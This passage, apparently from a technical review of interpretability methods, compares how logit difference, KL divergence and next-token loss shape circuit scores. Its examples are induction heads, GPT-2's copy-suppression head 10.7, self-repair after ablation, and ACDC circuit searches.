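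The same threshold can give circuits of different sizes even when the target stays the same. Conmy and colleagues repeated the search on logit difference at the same threshold of 0.067, but with zeros as replacement values, and got 177 edges instead of 98. The 177-edge circuit had a logit difference of −2.9 and a KL divergence of 3.35 nats.

To correct for size, we can interpolate linearly between the two KL circuits. At 98 edges, this gives a logit difference of about −1.05 and a divergence of 0.95 nats, both worse than the circuit found on logit difference. This is only weak evidence in favour of logit difference for this task, since scores need not change linearly as edges are added. A proper comparison would run both searches at many thresholds and compare circuits with equal numbers of edges on new prompts. Rounding errors are unlikely to interfere, because *The KL Divergence Is Never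 Negative, Except in PyTorch* finds that 2.4% of this model's edge scores are wrong at the default precision, with no effect on which edges rank highest.

Agreement with the hand-written circuit can't settle the question either. The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the edge list. It contains five of the hand-written circuit's heads and head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak had found to improve their circuit. Conmy and colleagues treat this resemblance as a success for the search. But the two circuits have nearly the same poor scores, so the search reproduced an explanation that leaves out much of what the model does.

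## Induction heads scored on next-token loss

Researchers found the circuits described so far using prompts they had written themselves, so they knew the right answer and could list the wrong ones. Ordinary text has an actual next token but no list of wrong answers, so loss is the obvious quantity to explain. Two studies from Redwood Research used loss to test an explanation of induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences. The explanation recovered 35% of the loss in one study and 28% in the other. These figures are less comparable than they look, because the studies averaged different things over different tokens. Their scores for single parts of the explanation differ by up to 26 percentage points.

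### The simple explanation of induction

Induction means predicting B after A because "A B" occurred earlier in the text. The model in these studies reads the surname "Dursley" as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has occurred once and the text reaches "urs" again, "ley" is a good guess.

An attention head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and it copies the values mostly from positions whose keys match the query well. The usual explanation of induction needs two heads in successive layers:

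1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from "ley" to the "urs" before it, and adds the information "the token before this one was urs" to the residual stream at "ley".
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer forms its query from the token "urs". This matches the key at "ley", which contains the information from step 1.
3. The induction head copies the token "ley" as its value, which raises the logit of "ley".

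On this account, the induction head's keys depend only on the previous-token head. Its queries and values depend only on the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer.

### Two tests on the same model

The two tests are in *Causal scrubbing* (Chan and colleagues, 2022) and the path patching study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They almost certainly used the same model. Both describe two layers of eight attention heads with no MLPs, where, unusually, information about token positions reaches the queries and keys but not the values. Both used the first 300 tokens of documents from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Both identified head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads, and Goldowsky-Dill worked on both studies. Conmy and colleagues later searched for circuits in "redwood_attn_2l", a model with the same layout,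 but they scored them on KL divergence and only at the second B of repeated pairs.

Causal scrubbing starts from a hypothesis about what each part of a model computes, and replaces activations in ways that shouldn't matter if it is right. Suppose one component only checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Its output on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its output on (8, 0, 4). If a component has no role, its output on any other input should do equally well. The algorithm works backwards from the model's output, making as many replacements of both kinds as the hypothesis permits, and then measures the loss.

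Path patching is a simpler version that uses only the second kind of replacement. It treats a model as a set of paths from input to output. For example, take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that add their outputs to a running total:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path. To test whether the path through both layers matters, we change only the first x:

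f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x) + x,

where x′ is another input. If a hypothesis treats several paths as unimportant, they all receive the same x′.

In their induction experiments, Chan and colleagues also made only the second kind of replacement, with one substitute text per example. The two methods would therefore alter the model in the same way for the same hypothesis. Both studies also use the same 0% baseline, a model in which heads 1.5 and 1.6 receive their input from another text and everything else stays intact. The percentages therefore measure how well a hypothesis accounts for the contribution of these two heads, not for the model's overall performance.

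The studies differ in how they turn losses into a score. Chan and colleagues use the loss recovered, calculated from average losses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take the size of the change at each token and then average:

share explained = 1 − average |L(hypothesis) − L(model)| / average |L(baseline) − L(model)|.

In the first study, the average loss was 0.160 for the intact model and 0.213 for the baseline, so the percentages are fractions of a 0.053 gap. In the second, the baseline changed the loss by an average of 0.702 nats per token, so replacing the two heads typically doubles or halves the probability of the actual next token.

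### Why the scores differ

| Part of the explanation | Average loss, selected tokens | Absolute change in loss, all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Values come only from token embeddings | 90% | 64.1% |
| Queries come only from token embeddings | 51% | 48.7% |
| Keys come only from the previous-token head | 79% | 53.3% |
| All three together | 35% | 28.2% |

Both studies find that the simple explanation is incomplete and that the queries are its weakest part. Chan and colleagues asked some of the researchers who had written about induction heads to guess the combined score, and their guesses roughly matched the actual score of 35%.

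The first difference is that Chan and colleagues scored only predictions made after tokens for which induction tends to help. To find these tokens, they compared two simple predictors. One used only how often each token follows another in the corpus. The other also raised the probability that token B follows token A each time B had followed A earlier in the same text, and lowered it each time a different token had. They kept each token A after which the second predictor did better on average. They report that scoring all tokens instead lowers the loss recovered.

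This selection depends on the current token, not the next one, so the test includes cases where induction gives the wrong answer. Chan and colleagues kept these cases deliberately because they wanted to explain what determines when the model uses induction, as well as how it carries it out. Conmy and colleagues instead scored only positions where repeating the pair is correct.

Induction heads sometimes promote the wrong token, so it matters whether changes in loss are averaged before or after taking absolute values. One text in the second study mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the model predicts "Folk" by induction. Weakening the induction heads makes "Jazz" more likely, so the loss falls. On ordinary text, decreases like this partly cancel the increases elsewhere, and the average change can be much smaller than the average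 absolute change.

Suppose replacing the heads raises the loss by 1.0 on half the tokens and lowers it by 0.8 on the other half.

| | Change on first half | Change on second half | Loss recovered | Absolute change explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads replaced | +1.0 | −0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Hypothesis A | +0.3 | −0.3 | 100% | 67% |
| Hypothesis B | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0% | 78% |

Hypothesis B is at least as close to the full model as A on every token, but A recovers all of the average loss and B recovers none. The absolute measure can therefore be higher or lower than the average-loss measure, and we can't convert a score on one into a score on the other.

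The last difference concerns the keys. Chan and colleagues allowed the previous-token head to pass on information only about the token immediately before, and took its attention pattern from the other text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues let the head use the current token or any earlier one. This looser restriction should make a high score easier to get, but their version scored 53%, compared with 79% for Chan and colleagues. The choice of tokens and the form of the average must have outweighed this advantage.

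### Refining the explanation

Both groups then let the induction heads use more information, in similar steps.

| What the induction heads may use | Average loss, selected tokens | Absolute change in loss, all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Simple explanation | 35% | 28.2% |
| Also what other first-layer heads pass on about the same tokens | 62% | 48.6% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 76% | 55.2% |
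| Last refinement in the main text (different in each study) | 86% | 73.5% |

The second row is there because many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position. They add a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream, and the induction heads could have learned to read that copy as well as the original. The third row covers longer matches. After "D urs", matching both tokens to an earlier "D urs" gives better evidence for "ley" than matching only "urs".

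The last step in *Causal scrubbing* deals with three first-layer heads that attend to all earlier copies of the current token. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head intact recovered 91% of the loss but revealed little about what they contribute. Chan and colleagues therefore replaced the three heads with idealised versions that attend only to their own position, and returned to the restricted previous-token head. This more specific hypothesis recovered 86%.

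The published summaries give different final figures, all correct, because the figures belong to different hypotheses. The project overview gives 86%, while the detailed account opens with 89% and reports both 91% and 86% in its main text. The 89% belongs to a further hypothesis in an appendix, which adds a rule for when the previous-token head attends elsewhere, for example after "a" or a quotation mark. The 91% is the highest because its hypothesis leaves the most of the model untouched, so that hypothesis isn't the best explanation of the three.

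### A head with a second job

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues made their last refinement after looking at individual tokens. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, their three-token hypothesis made the loss too high on repeated words such as "Bat" and "Newport", even where induction would not predict them. They propose that head 1.5 also does a more general kind of copying, which they call parroting. The head attends to earlier tokens of a kind that often recur in a text, such as names, and raises their predicted probability of coming next, whatever the current token is. In another text, it kept attending to "Brazil" and "UFC".

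To separate the two habits, they scored the three-token hypothesis on two subsets of tokens. The first was the set Chan and colleagues had used, and the second contained tokens that had already occurred in the text and were not among the 200 most common. The last row of the table follows from the other two rows.

| | All text | Tokens selected for induction | Repeated uncommon tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
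| Average change with the head's input replaced (nats) | 0.432 | 0.907 | 1.444 |
| Average change under the hypothesis (nats) | 0.244 | 0.219 | 0.777 |
| Share explained | 44% | 76% | 46% |

In this table, the baseline for all text is 0.432 and the share explained is 44%, compared with 0.702 and 55% elsewhere in the paper. The table probably covers only head 1.5, since the surrounding discussion is about that head, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

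The three-token hypothesis explains much more on the tokens selected for induction than on ordinary text. Its 76% matches the score that Chan and colleagues got for their own three-token hypothesis on average loss. So the choice of tokens probably accounts for most of the gap between 76% and 55% in the earlier table, and the use of absolute values for less of it. The comparison is rough because the first figure may cover one head instead of two, and because the hypotheses about the keys differ. Chan and colleagues let the keys use the token at the attended position, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not yet do.

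The underlying losses are harder to reconcile. Since a loss can't be negative, the average absolute change can't exceed the sum of the two average losses, which is 0.160 + 0.213 = 0.373 nats in *Causal scrubbing*. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report an average absolute change of 0.907 for what they describe as the same subset. One possible reason is that Chan and colleagues divided the total loss by the number of all tokens instead of the number of selected tokens. That would shrink both losses by the same factor and leave the percentages unchanged.

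Parroting could also explain why the key score drops so much on ordinary text while the query score hardly moves. To parrot "Newport", head 1.5 has to recognise "Newport" at the earlier position. Under the simple explanation, the keys at that position can contain little except the preceding token, so parroting stops working. The queries matter much less because parroting works the same way whatever the current token is. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues let head 1.5's keys use the token at the attended position, the score rose by 18.3 points to 73.5%.

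Both studies identified their induction heads by attention patterns on repeated text, which does not guarantee that the heads do only induction. *Some common confusion about induction heads* similarly distinguishes two definitions in the literature, one of a mechanism in two-layer models and the other of a behaviour on repeated random tokens. Evidence for the behaviour isn't evidence for the mechanism. Quick experiments in *How Do Induction Heads Actually Work in Transformers With Finite Capacity?* also suggest that the ideal mechanism is incomplete in a two-layer model. Saanum (2025), in *Not All Induction Heads Are Created Equal*, found that some induction heads in a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, prefer the most recent continuation of a repeated token and others the earliest. Some heads also take into account what came before the repeated token.

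Loss on ordinary text reflects every effect these heads have on the probability of the next token. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation of induction is wrong or that the heads also do things other than induction, and both contribute to the 28.2%.

### The case for expected loss

Chan and colleagues prefer average loss, or expected loss, so that they don't have to explain noise, and the *Causal scrubbing* appendix has a small example of such noise. A model has to predict a·x₁² + b·x₂² from two independent inputs that average zero. It has only one neuron, which squares a weighted sum:

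(c·x₁ + d·x₂)² + e = c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cd·x₁x₂ + e.

The first two terms are useful. The third is interference, an error that arises because both inputs share a neuron. If we take the third term from another random example, nearly every prediction changes, but the average squared error stays the same, because the replacement is as large on average and equally unrelated to the right answer. A hypothesis that treats the term as noise therefore recovers 100% of the expected loss. It would do worse on a measure that compares the outputs one by one, although it omits nothing that helps the model.

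The same appendix gives a case where this leniency is excessive. If we split the interference into two equal halves and take each from a different example, the errors partly average out and the term's variance halves. The altered model then has a lower loss than the real one, so a hypothesis could leave out something useful and still match the original loss. Path patching avoids this because it gives all the unimportant paths the same substitute input.

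A reader of the *Causal scrubbing* appendix questioned the choice of expected loss as the target. A defender replied that loss is meaningful in itself, while few people care about the distance from a model's original output for its own sake.

That reader's counterexample was a network that has learned to output sin(x), scored on data where the right answer is always 0. A hypothesis that the network computes cos(x) has the same average squared error, so it recovers 100% of the loss, though the two functions are quite different. The defender answered that this is the right result if the question is why the network does as badly as it does. To explain why it outputs sin(x), we should measure how far the hypothesis's output is from sin(x).

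The defender also pointed out that matching the outputs doesn't guarantee a complete explanation. If a model computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) with three components, a circuit containing one of the positive components reproduces the output exactly but omits the other two. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for path patching. If the answer is decided by a majority of many identical components, any majority of them gets a perfect score. Matching a target quantity can show that a set of paths is enough to produce a behaviour, but not that it includes everything the model uses.

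The argument from noise is weaker when the aim is to understand a model's mistakes. A reviewer of *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object identification*, a companion post to the paper on that circuit, writes that explaining only the model's successes is then not enough. Induction regularly produces mistakes such as predicting "Folk" where the text has "Jazz", and an average over the whole text can hide them.

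### Cancellation and the choice of per-token loss

Scheurer and colleagues (2023) criticised expected loss in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, the source of the summing program described earlier. But expected loss behaved as it should in one of their tests on small artificial programs. The program added four digits in a fixed order, and they tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The loss rose as more of a hypothesis's intermediate steps were wrong.

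In another test, expected loss failed to reject a false hypothesis. The task is to output 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, but the program outputs the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The false hypothesis is that only the second bit matters. Replacing the first bit at random leaves the average error at one half, which Scheurer and colleagues count as 100% recovered. Strictly, the percentage is undefined, because random guessing has the same average error and there is no gap to recover. The absolute measure correctly gives 0% explained, because the replacement changes the error on half of the inputs, as often as replacing both bits does.

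The original model's loss limits how much improvements on some tokens can cancel damage on others. In the induction experiment, the intact model's average loss is 0.160, three times the 0.053 gap that the percentages refer to. In principle, improvements could therefore hide average damage three times as large as the whole effect of the induction heads. Nothing suggests cancellation on that scale, but the average loss can't rule it out.

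Readers of the article proposed several remedies, including averaging the absolute change in loss on each example, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later did, and searching for the permitted replacements that make a hypothesis look worst. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that looking at the worst case would avoid cancellation, but thought it might be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is. Researchers at Redwood told Scheurer and colleagues that they had also begun to examine the loss on individual examples. The original team apparently hadn't settled the question either, since one participant described the appendix's treatment of it as controversial even among the authors.

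Absolute loss prevents errors on different tokens from cancelling, but it still depends only on the probability of the actual next token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues hope this leaves fewer paths to explain, but we can't check that for induction because their paper gives no KL scores for these hypotheses.

Scoring a circuit on next-token loss can be misleading wherever induction predicts the wrong token. Suppose that after the second "Newport" the full model gives "Folk" a probability of 0.60 and "Jazz" 0.05, while a circuit gives them 0.10 and 0.05, with the rest spread over other tokens in the original proportions. The circuit has lost most of the induction behaviour. But if the text continues with "Jazz", the circuit's loss is identical to the full model's, so this token counts as perfectly explained even though the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.76 nats.

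In their discussion of limitations, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend measures without cancellation, such as average KL divergence. They add that Wang and colleagues' score for the indirect-object circuit compares two averages, so cancellation can affect it too. Their own use of absolute loss is consistent with this, since it also prevents cancellation between tokens. For induction, KL divergence has the further advantage of measuring the prediction the heads produce even when the text continues differently. Expected loss is still the better target for finding out how much induction contributes to the model's overall performance.

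### Interpreting the percentages

Even with an agreed target quantity, it isn't obvious how good 35% or 86% is. In the other main experiment in *Causal scrubbing*, a small model checked whether brackets were balanced, and the most detailed hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss. That still left a loss of 1.22, worse than the 0.57 from a constant guess based on how often the brackets balance. The induction baseline is much less extreme because it disables only two heads, so 72% would be harder to achieve there.

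Causal scrubbing can also give low scores on logit difference. In the comments on *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object identification*, a Redwood researcher describes using it to test the indirect-object circuit on this measure, with separate inputs to each head's queries, keys and values. When all paths through the MLPs were allowed, the altered model kept 50% of the original logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points across examples. A stricter version that allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads kept 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 points. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% on the same measure. The lower scores therefore come at least partly from replacing more of the model's internal signals, and the 35% for induction may be due as much to this strictness as to the use of loss.

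A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind *Causal scrubbing*, wrote of such percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Shlegeris would have taken a score of 95% as a sign that an explanation was basically correct, but couldn't tell whether lower scores meant it was mostly right or too incomplete to be useful. As a remedy, Shlegeris suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

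In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the method's score the most reasonable one available, but had come to doubt that researchers could find very faithful explanations of anything larger than a toy model. The team had stopped working on interpretability partly because of the poor results. Another commenter replied that few others had adopted the method partly because of its low scores, but that it had worked well on very small models. In their own tests, a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up.

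## A copy-suppressing attention head on ordinary text

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small makes tokens from earlier in the text less likely to come up again, the reverse of what induction heads do. It is one of the two negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, where it lowers the logit of "Mary", the right answer. Judged only on that task's logit difference, the head makes the model worse. McDougall and colleagues found that on OpenWebText it slightly improves the model's predictions, mainly by correcting earlier components that copy too readily.

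### How the head works

Their main example is the phrase "All's fair in love and". Without head 10.7, GPT-2 small continues with "love" instead of "war". The head prevents this in three steps, which McDougall and colleagues call copy suppression:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, here "love".
2. The head's query at the last position reflects this prediction, so the head attends back to the earlier "love".
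3. The head adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love".

These steps happen whether or not the prediction is right. On the indirect-object task, the name movers correctly predict "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit.

McDougall and colleagues first looked for this mechanism in the head's weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends only to that token, the token is among the ten it suppresses most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". To test step 2, they built a query from one token's unembedding vector, as if the model were predicting that token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head's best match was the same token.

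They also sampled real predictions from the 5% on which the head had the greatest effect. In 80% of the sample, the model was already predicting a token from the context, and the head attended to that token and lowered its logit. The head often suppresses closely related tokens too. In a text about "prisons", for example, it lowers the logit of "prison".

### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

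To measure how much of the head's behaviour this account covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. A head's output at one position is a sum of vectors, one from each token it attends to (the source tokens). Their ablation keeps vectors only from the 5% of source tokens that the model predicts most strongly at that point, and replaces the rest with averages. From each remaining vector, it keeps only the part that lowers the logit of its source token.

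They used the KL score from the first section, with mean ablation of the head as the baseline. The score covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, which accounts for most of the head's influence on loss.

| Restriction | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Keep only the strongly predicted source tokens | 95.2% |
| Keep only the suppression of the source token | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |
| Both, on the 1% of tokens where mean ablation changes the output most | 88.1% |

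The 95.2% comes from a lenient test. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, the ablation leaves 50 source tokens intact, with the head's original attention weights. The test therefore shows which tokens matter for the head's effect, but not what determines how strongly the head attends to each.

A stricter test in an appendix recalculated the attention using only the part of the residual stream that points towards each token's unembedding vector. This recovered just 25% of the KL divergence. Adding related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised the figure to 61%. The head's queries must therefore contain information that the simple account leaves out. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing write in their companion post, *All's Fair in Love and Love*, that they had long believed the unembedding direction was the main input, because none of their earlier experiments could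 have shown otherwise.

Head 10.7's score of 76.9% was the highest of any head in the last three layers, but the restrictions preserved more than 50% of the KL divergence for many of the other heads too. A score of 50% is therefore weak evidence that a head does copy suppression.

### The same account scored on loss

McDougall and colleagues also scored the ablation on next-token loss, in both of the ways that the induction studies used.

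| Target quantity | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average absolute change in loss | 45% |

Much of the gap between 76.9% and 45% could be due to how the two measures scale. As the docstring results showed, KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the logits, while the absolute change in loss grows in proportion to it. If the restricted head missed the same fraction e of the original head's effect on every logit, it would score 1 − e² on KL divergence and about 1 − e on absolute loss. A KL score of 76.9% gives e = 0.48, so the score on absolute loss would be about 52%, not far above the actual 45%. Copy suppression may therefore account for only about half of the head's effect on a typical token.

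A uniform error would also give about 52% on the average change in loss, so the actual 82% suggests that errors on different tokens partly cancel. Much cancellation is possible because the head raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowers it on.

McDougall and colleagues give another reason for the low score on absolute loss. Their ablation discards the head's effects on unlikely tokens. These effects hardly count towards KL divergence, but they change the loss whenever one of those tokens comes next. As evidence, they show that a large change in loss with almost no KL divergence is more common than the opposite. But the squaring would produce the same pattern, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from unlikely tokens.

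### Harmful on the task, useful on text

On ordinary text, head 10.7 lowers GPT-2 small's average loss slightly. The loss axis on the chart of its effect runs only from 3.030 to 3.044 nats. A benefit of 0.014 nats per token, the full range of that axis, would mean the head raises the geometric mean probability of the actual next token by 1.4%. A footnote in the same paper puts the benefit of the head's direct effect above 0.05 nats. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and the footnote may have a misplaced decimal point.

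A head can lower the average loss by suppressing right answers as well as wrong ones, provided the model is overconfident. Let p be the probability that the model gives a copied token and r the share of cases in which that token really comes next. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the expected loss is

−r ln p − (1 − r) ln(1 − p).

Raising the copied token's logit changes this loss at a rate of p − r, so lowering it reduces the loss whenever p is greater than r. Suppose earlier layers give copied tokens a probability of 0.8, but only 60% of them are right. A head that lowers their logits by 0.98 brings the probability down to 0.6.

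| | Share of cases | Loss without the head | Loss with the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied token is right | 60% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Another token is right | 40% | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Average | | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The head does harm in most cases but still improves the average. Every indirect-object prompt belongs in the first row, because copying the name that occurs once is always right on those prompts. The head would therefore look harmful on them even if researchers scored it on loss. Logit difference can also show the head's benefit on other prompts. When the text about Newport continues with "Jazz", suppressing "Folk" raises the logit difference in favour of "Jazz". So the opposite verdicts on head 10.7 come mainly from the choice of prompts, and the target quantity affects the size of the harm or benefit.

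In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher and colleagues report a similar pattern in prompts that contradict what a model has learned. The heads that favour the true fact over the prompt's false statement seem to do so by general copy suppression, and strengthening them can also suppress correct facts.

Two measurements support the idea that head 10.7 reduces overconfidence. Most heads make GPT-2's predictions more concentrated, but this one spreads them out. Comparing predicted probabilities with how often the predictions come true also shows that the head makes the model less overconfident. McDougall and colleagues write that removing the head's direct effect takes the model from overconfident to underconfident. Removing a head that reduces overconfidence should do the opposite, so they probably swapped the two words.

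These results describe the head's effect in the trained model, which may not be why the head formed. McDougall and colleagues also consider that it might correct for early layers copying too readily, or offset a side effect of GPT-2 using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The shared matrix can't fully explain copy suppression, because they also found a weaker form of it in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

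*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the idea about early copying. In the four smallest of six Pythia models, the logit difference on the indirect-object task rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls. Across training checkpoints, copy suppression broadly followed the size of this overshoot. The researchers didn't intervene in training, so the link could have another cause.

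### Self-repair

When researchers ablate the heads that predict "Mary", head 10.7 has less to suppress, so the logit of "Mary" falls by less than those heads contributed. This effect of copy suppression is one form of self-repair, in which later components offset part of an ablation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3 logits.

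To measure how much copy suppression contributes on the indirect-object task, McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small and recorded the change in each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two negative name movers, accounted for 39% of the total change. In a separate test, they removed the name movers' signal from the input to the negative heads, which then attended about equally to both names. Most of the remaining self-repair came from backup heads, which work differently. Name movers normally make backup heads attend less to "Mary", so when the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend to it more and raise its logit.

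McGrath and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that self-repair also occurs when whole layers are removed. It occurs even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have taught it to compensate. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text after removing single heads in several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token.

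Part of this effect comes from the normalisation just before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by a scale S. Ablating a head often shrinks the stream, so the new scale S′ is smaller and the remaining logits grow. If no other component responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If S/S′ is 1.02, the right token's logit is 15 above the average and the head contributed 0.5, ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The same rescaling adds only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.5, so logit difference is less sensitive to it. The rescaling also makes every prediction slightly more confident, which can raise or lower the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They call this a rough indication, because they had to cap each token's value between 0%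 and 100% to stop a few extreme tokens from dominating the average.

### Is it really repair?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair is opposition that existed before the ablation. Instead of deleting a component's signal, they varied its strength λ. At λ = 1 the component has its normal value, and at λ = −1 it has its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. Between these points, the contribution of a later component roughly followed a straight line:

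contribution = own + γλ.

A negative γ means the later component contributes more as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Most of their evidence comes from testing four larger models on true-or-false questions. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, their intervention could reach ten heads. Seven of these followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

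The result fits head 10.7's mechanism well. The claim that a backup head was opposing the answer all along is harder to support, because backup heads contribute little in the intact model. A head with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 would follow the line exactly and respond in proportion to the lost signal, as Ahmad and colleagues claim, but its net contribution before the ablation, at λ = 1, would be zero. The line also doesn't distinguish a head that suppresses less from one that copies more.

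Their analysis matters for comparing ablation methods. Suppose a component's activation is 3 on one prompt and 1 on the matched prompt. Replacing the 3 with the mean of 2 moves λ from 1 to 0, but replacing it with zero moves λ to −2. Zero ablation therefore changes the signal three times as much, so later components may appear to repair up to three times as much damage. The actual ratio would probably be lower, because the response was linear only between −1 and 1 and levelled off below −1.

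Gupta and colleagues split the repair on the indirect-object task into its sources. In GPT-2 XL, copy-suppressing heads normally lower the logit difference by 0.41, about 9% of its value. Ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit, triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced suppression supplied 0.32 of this, or about a third, other components supplied 0.51, and normalisation accounted for the rest. Reduced suppression had a similar share in GPT-2 small, 39%, although the two studies calculate the share differently.

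They also ablated retrieval heads with similar total contributions in Pythia models of different sizes. In one version, they kept the outputs of the copy-suppressing heads and selected backup heads at their original values, so these heads could not respond to the ablation.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with those heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
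| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smaller model, ablating these heads slightly improved the logit difference, so an ordinary ablation test would suggest that they were useless. In the larger model, ablating them lowered the logit difference by about two thirds of their contribution. The larger model's copy-suppressing heads normally lower the logit difference by only about 5%, compared with 25% in the smaller model, so less suppression can be removed to offset the ablation. Training on a task can also increase self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that it grew for head 9.9, a name mover, during fine-tuning on the indirect-object task.

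### What self-repair does to circuit scores

Rushing and Nanda think that imperfect self-repair rarely hides a circuit's most important components, because a few components matter far more than the rest. It is more likely to hide borderline components, especially if some receive more repair than others.

Self-repair can distort measurements on ordinary text as well. When McDougall and colleagues cut all of head 10.7's connections to later components but left its direct effect intact, the loss increased. About half of the increase disappeared when they restored the connection to head 11.10. Without that connection, head 11.10's input doesn't reflect that head 10.7 has already suppressed a token, so head 11.10 suppresses it again. Restoring the connection made little difference to the KL divergence.

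A whole circuit's score can hide two omissions that offset each other. Suppose copying heads add 4 to the logit difference and negative heads subtract a quarter of whatever the copying heads add, so the full model's logit difference is 3. A circuit with no negative heads and only three quarters of the copying also has a logit difference of 3, so it scores 100%. Adding the negative heads, which are part of the model's mechanism, would lower its logit difference to 2.25 and its score to 75%.

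Testing the circuit on more varied text could expose the problem, because head 10.7 doesn't suppress every copied token by the same proportion. Switching to loss or KL divergence wouldn't expose it if the circuit's other logits also matched the model's, because the two outputs would be identical.

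## Searching for circuits with different target quantities

In an automated search, the target quantity determines both which components end up in the circuit and how good the finished circuit looks. The docstring circuits with 34, 98 and 258 edges came from one such search algorithm, Conmy and colleagues' ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Their experiments compare targets most directly, because they ran the same algorithm on the same tasks with KL divergence and with each task's own metric as the target.

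### How ACDC works

ACDC starts with the full model and tries to remove every edge once:

1. Run the model on the replacement prompts and store all activations.
2. Start at the output and work back towards the input. At each component, go through the incoming edges one by one, beginning with those from the latest layers.
3. Replace the value that the edge carries with the stored one, and measure the average KL divergence from the full model.
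4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

If H is the set of edges still in the circuit, the condition for removing an edge e is

D(model, H without e) − D(model, H) < τ.

Using another target changes only this line. For any quantity F on which lower is better, the condition becomes F(H without e) − F(H) < τ. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which contradicts its own convention that lower is better.) For logit difference, where higher is better, F is minus the logit difference, so the search removes an edge if

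LD(H) − LD(H without e) < τ.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC with a KL target on five Pythia models. For the largest, which has 80,581 edges, they used a threshold of 0.00063 nats and kept 2.6% of the edges. The resulting circuit's divergence from the full model was 0.50 nats, about 800 times the threshold. Two searches with the same threshold can therefore produce circuits with very different divergences from the full model.

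### Overshoot and negative heads

When the target is logit difference, the search keeps an edge only if removing it lowers the logit difference by at least τ. It drops any edge whose removal raises the logit difference, whatever the threshold. This removes the negative heads, and the remaining circuit can do the task better than the model.

On the indirect-object task, Conmy and colleagues found circuits with logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. A logit difference of 4.11 makes "Mary" about 61 times as likely as "John", and a difference of 15 makes it over three million times as likely. Values this high occurred only in circuits with few edges. When they searched using logit difference, they did not find the negative name movers at any threshold.

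KL divergence penalises a circuit for favouring "Mary" too strongly, so a search on KL should tend to keep negative heads, but it kept them only when the threshold was very low. At τ = 0.0575, the search found a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed, but none were negative. At τ = 0.00398, it found the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10. That circuit had 443 edges and also included heads not on the list, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

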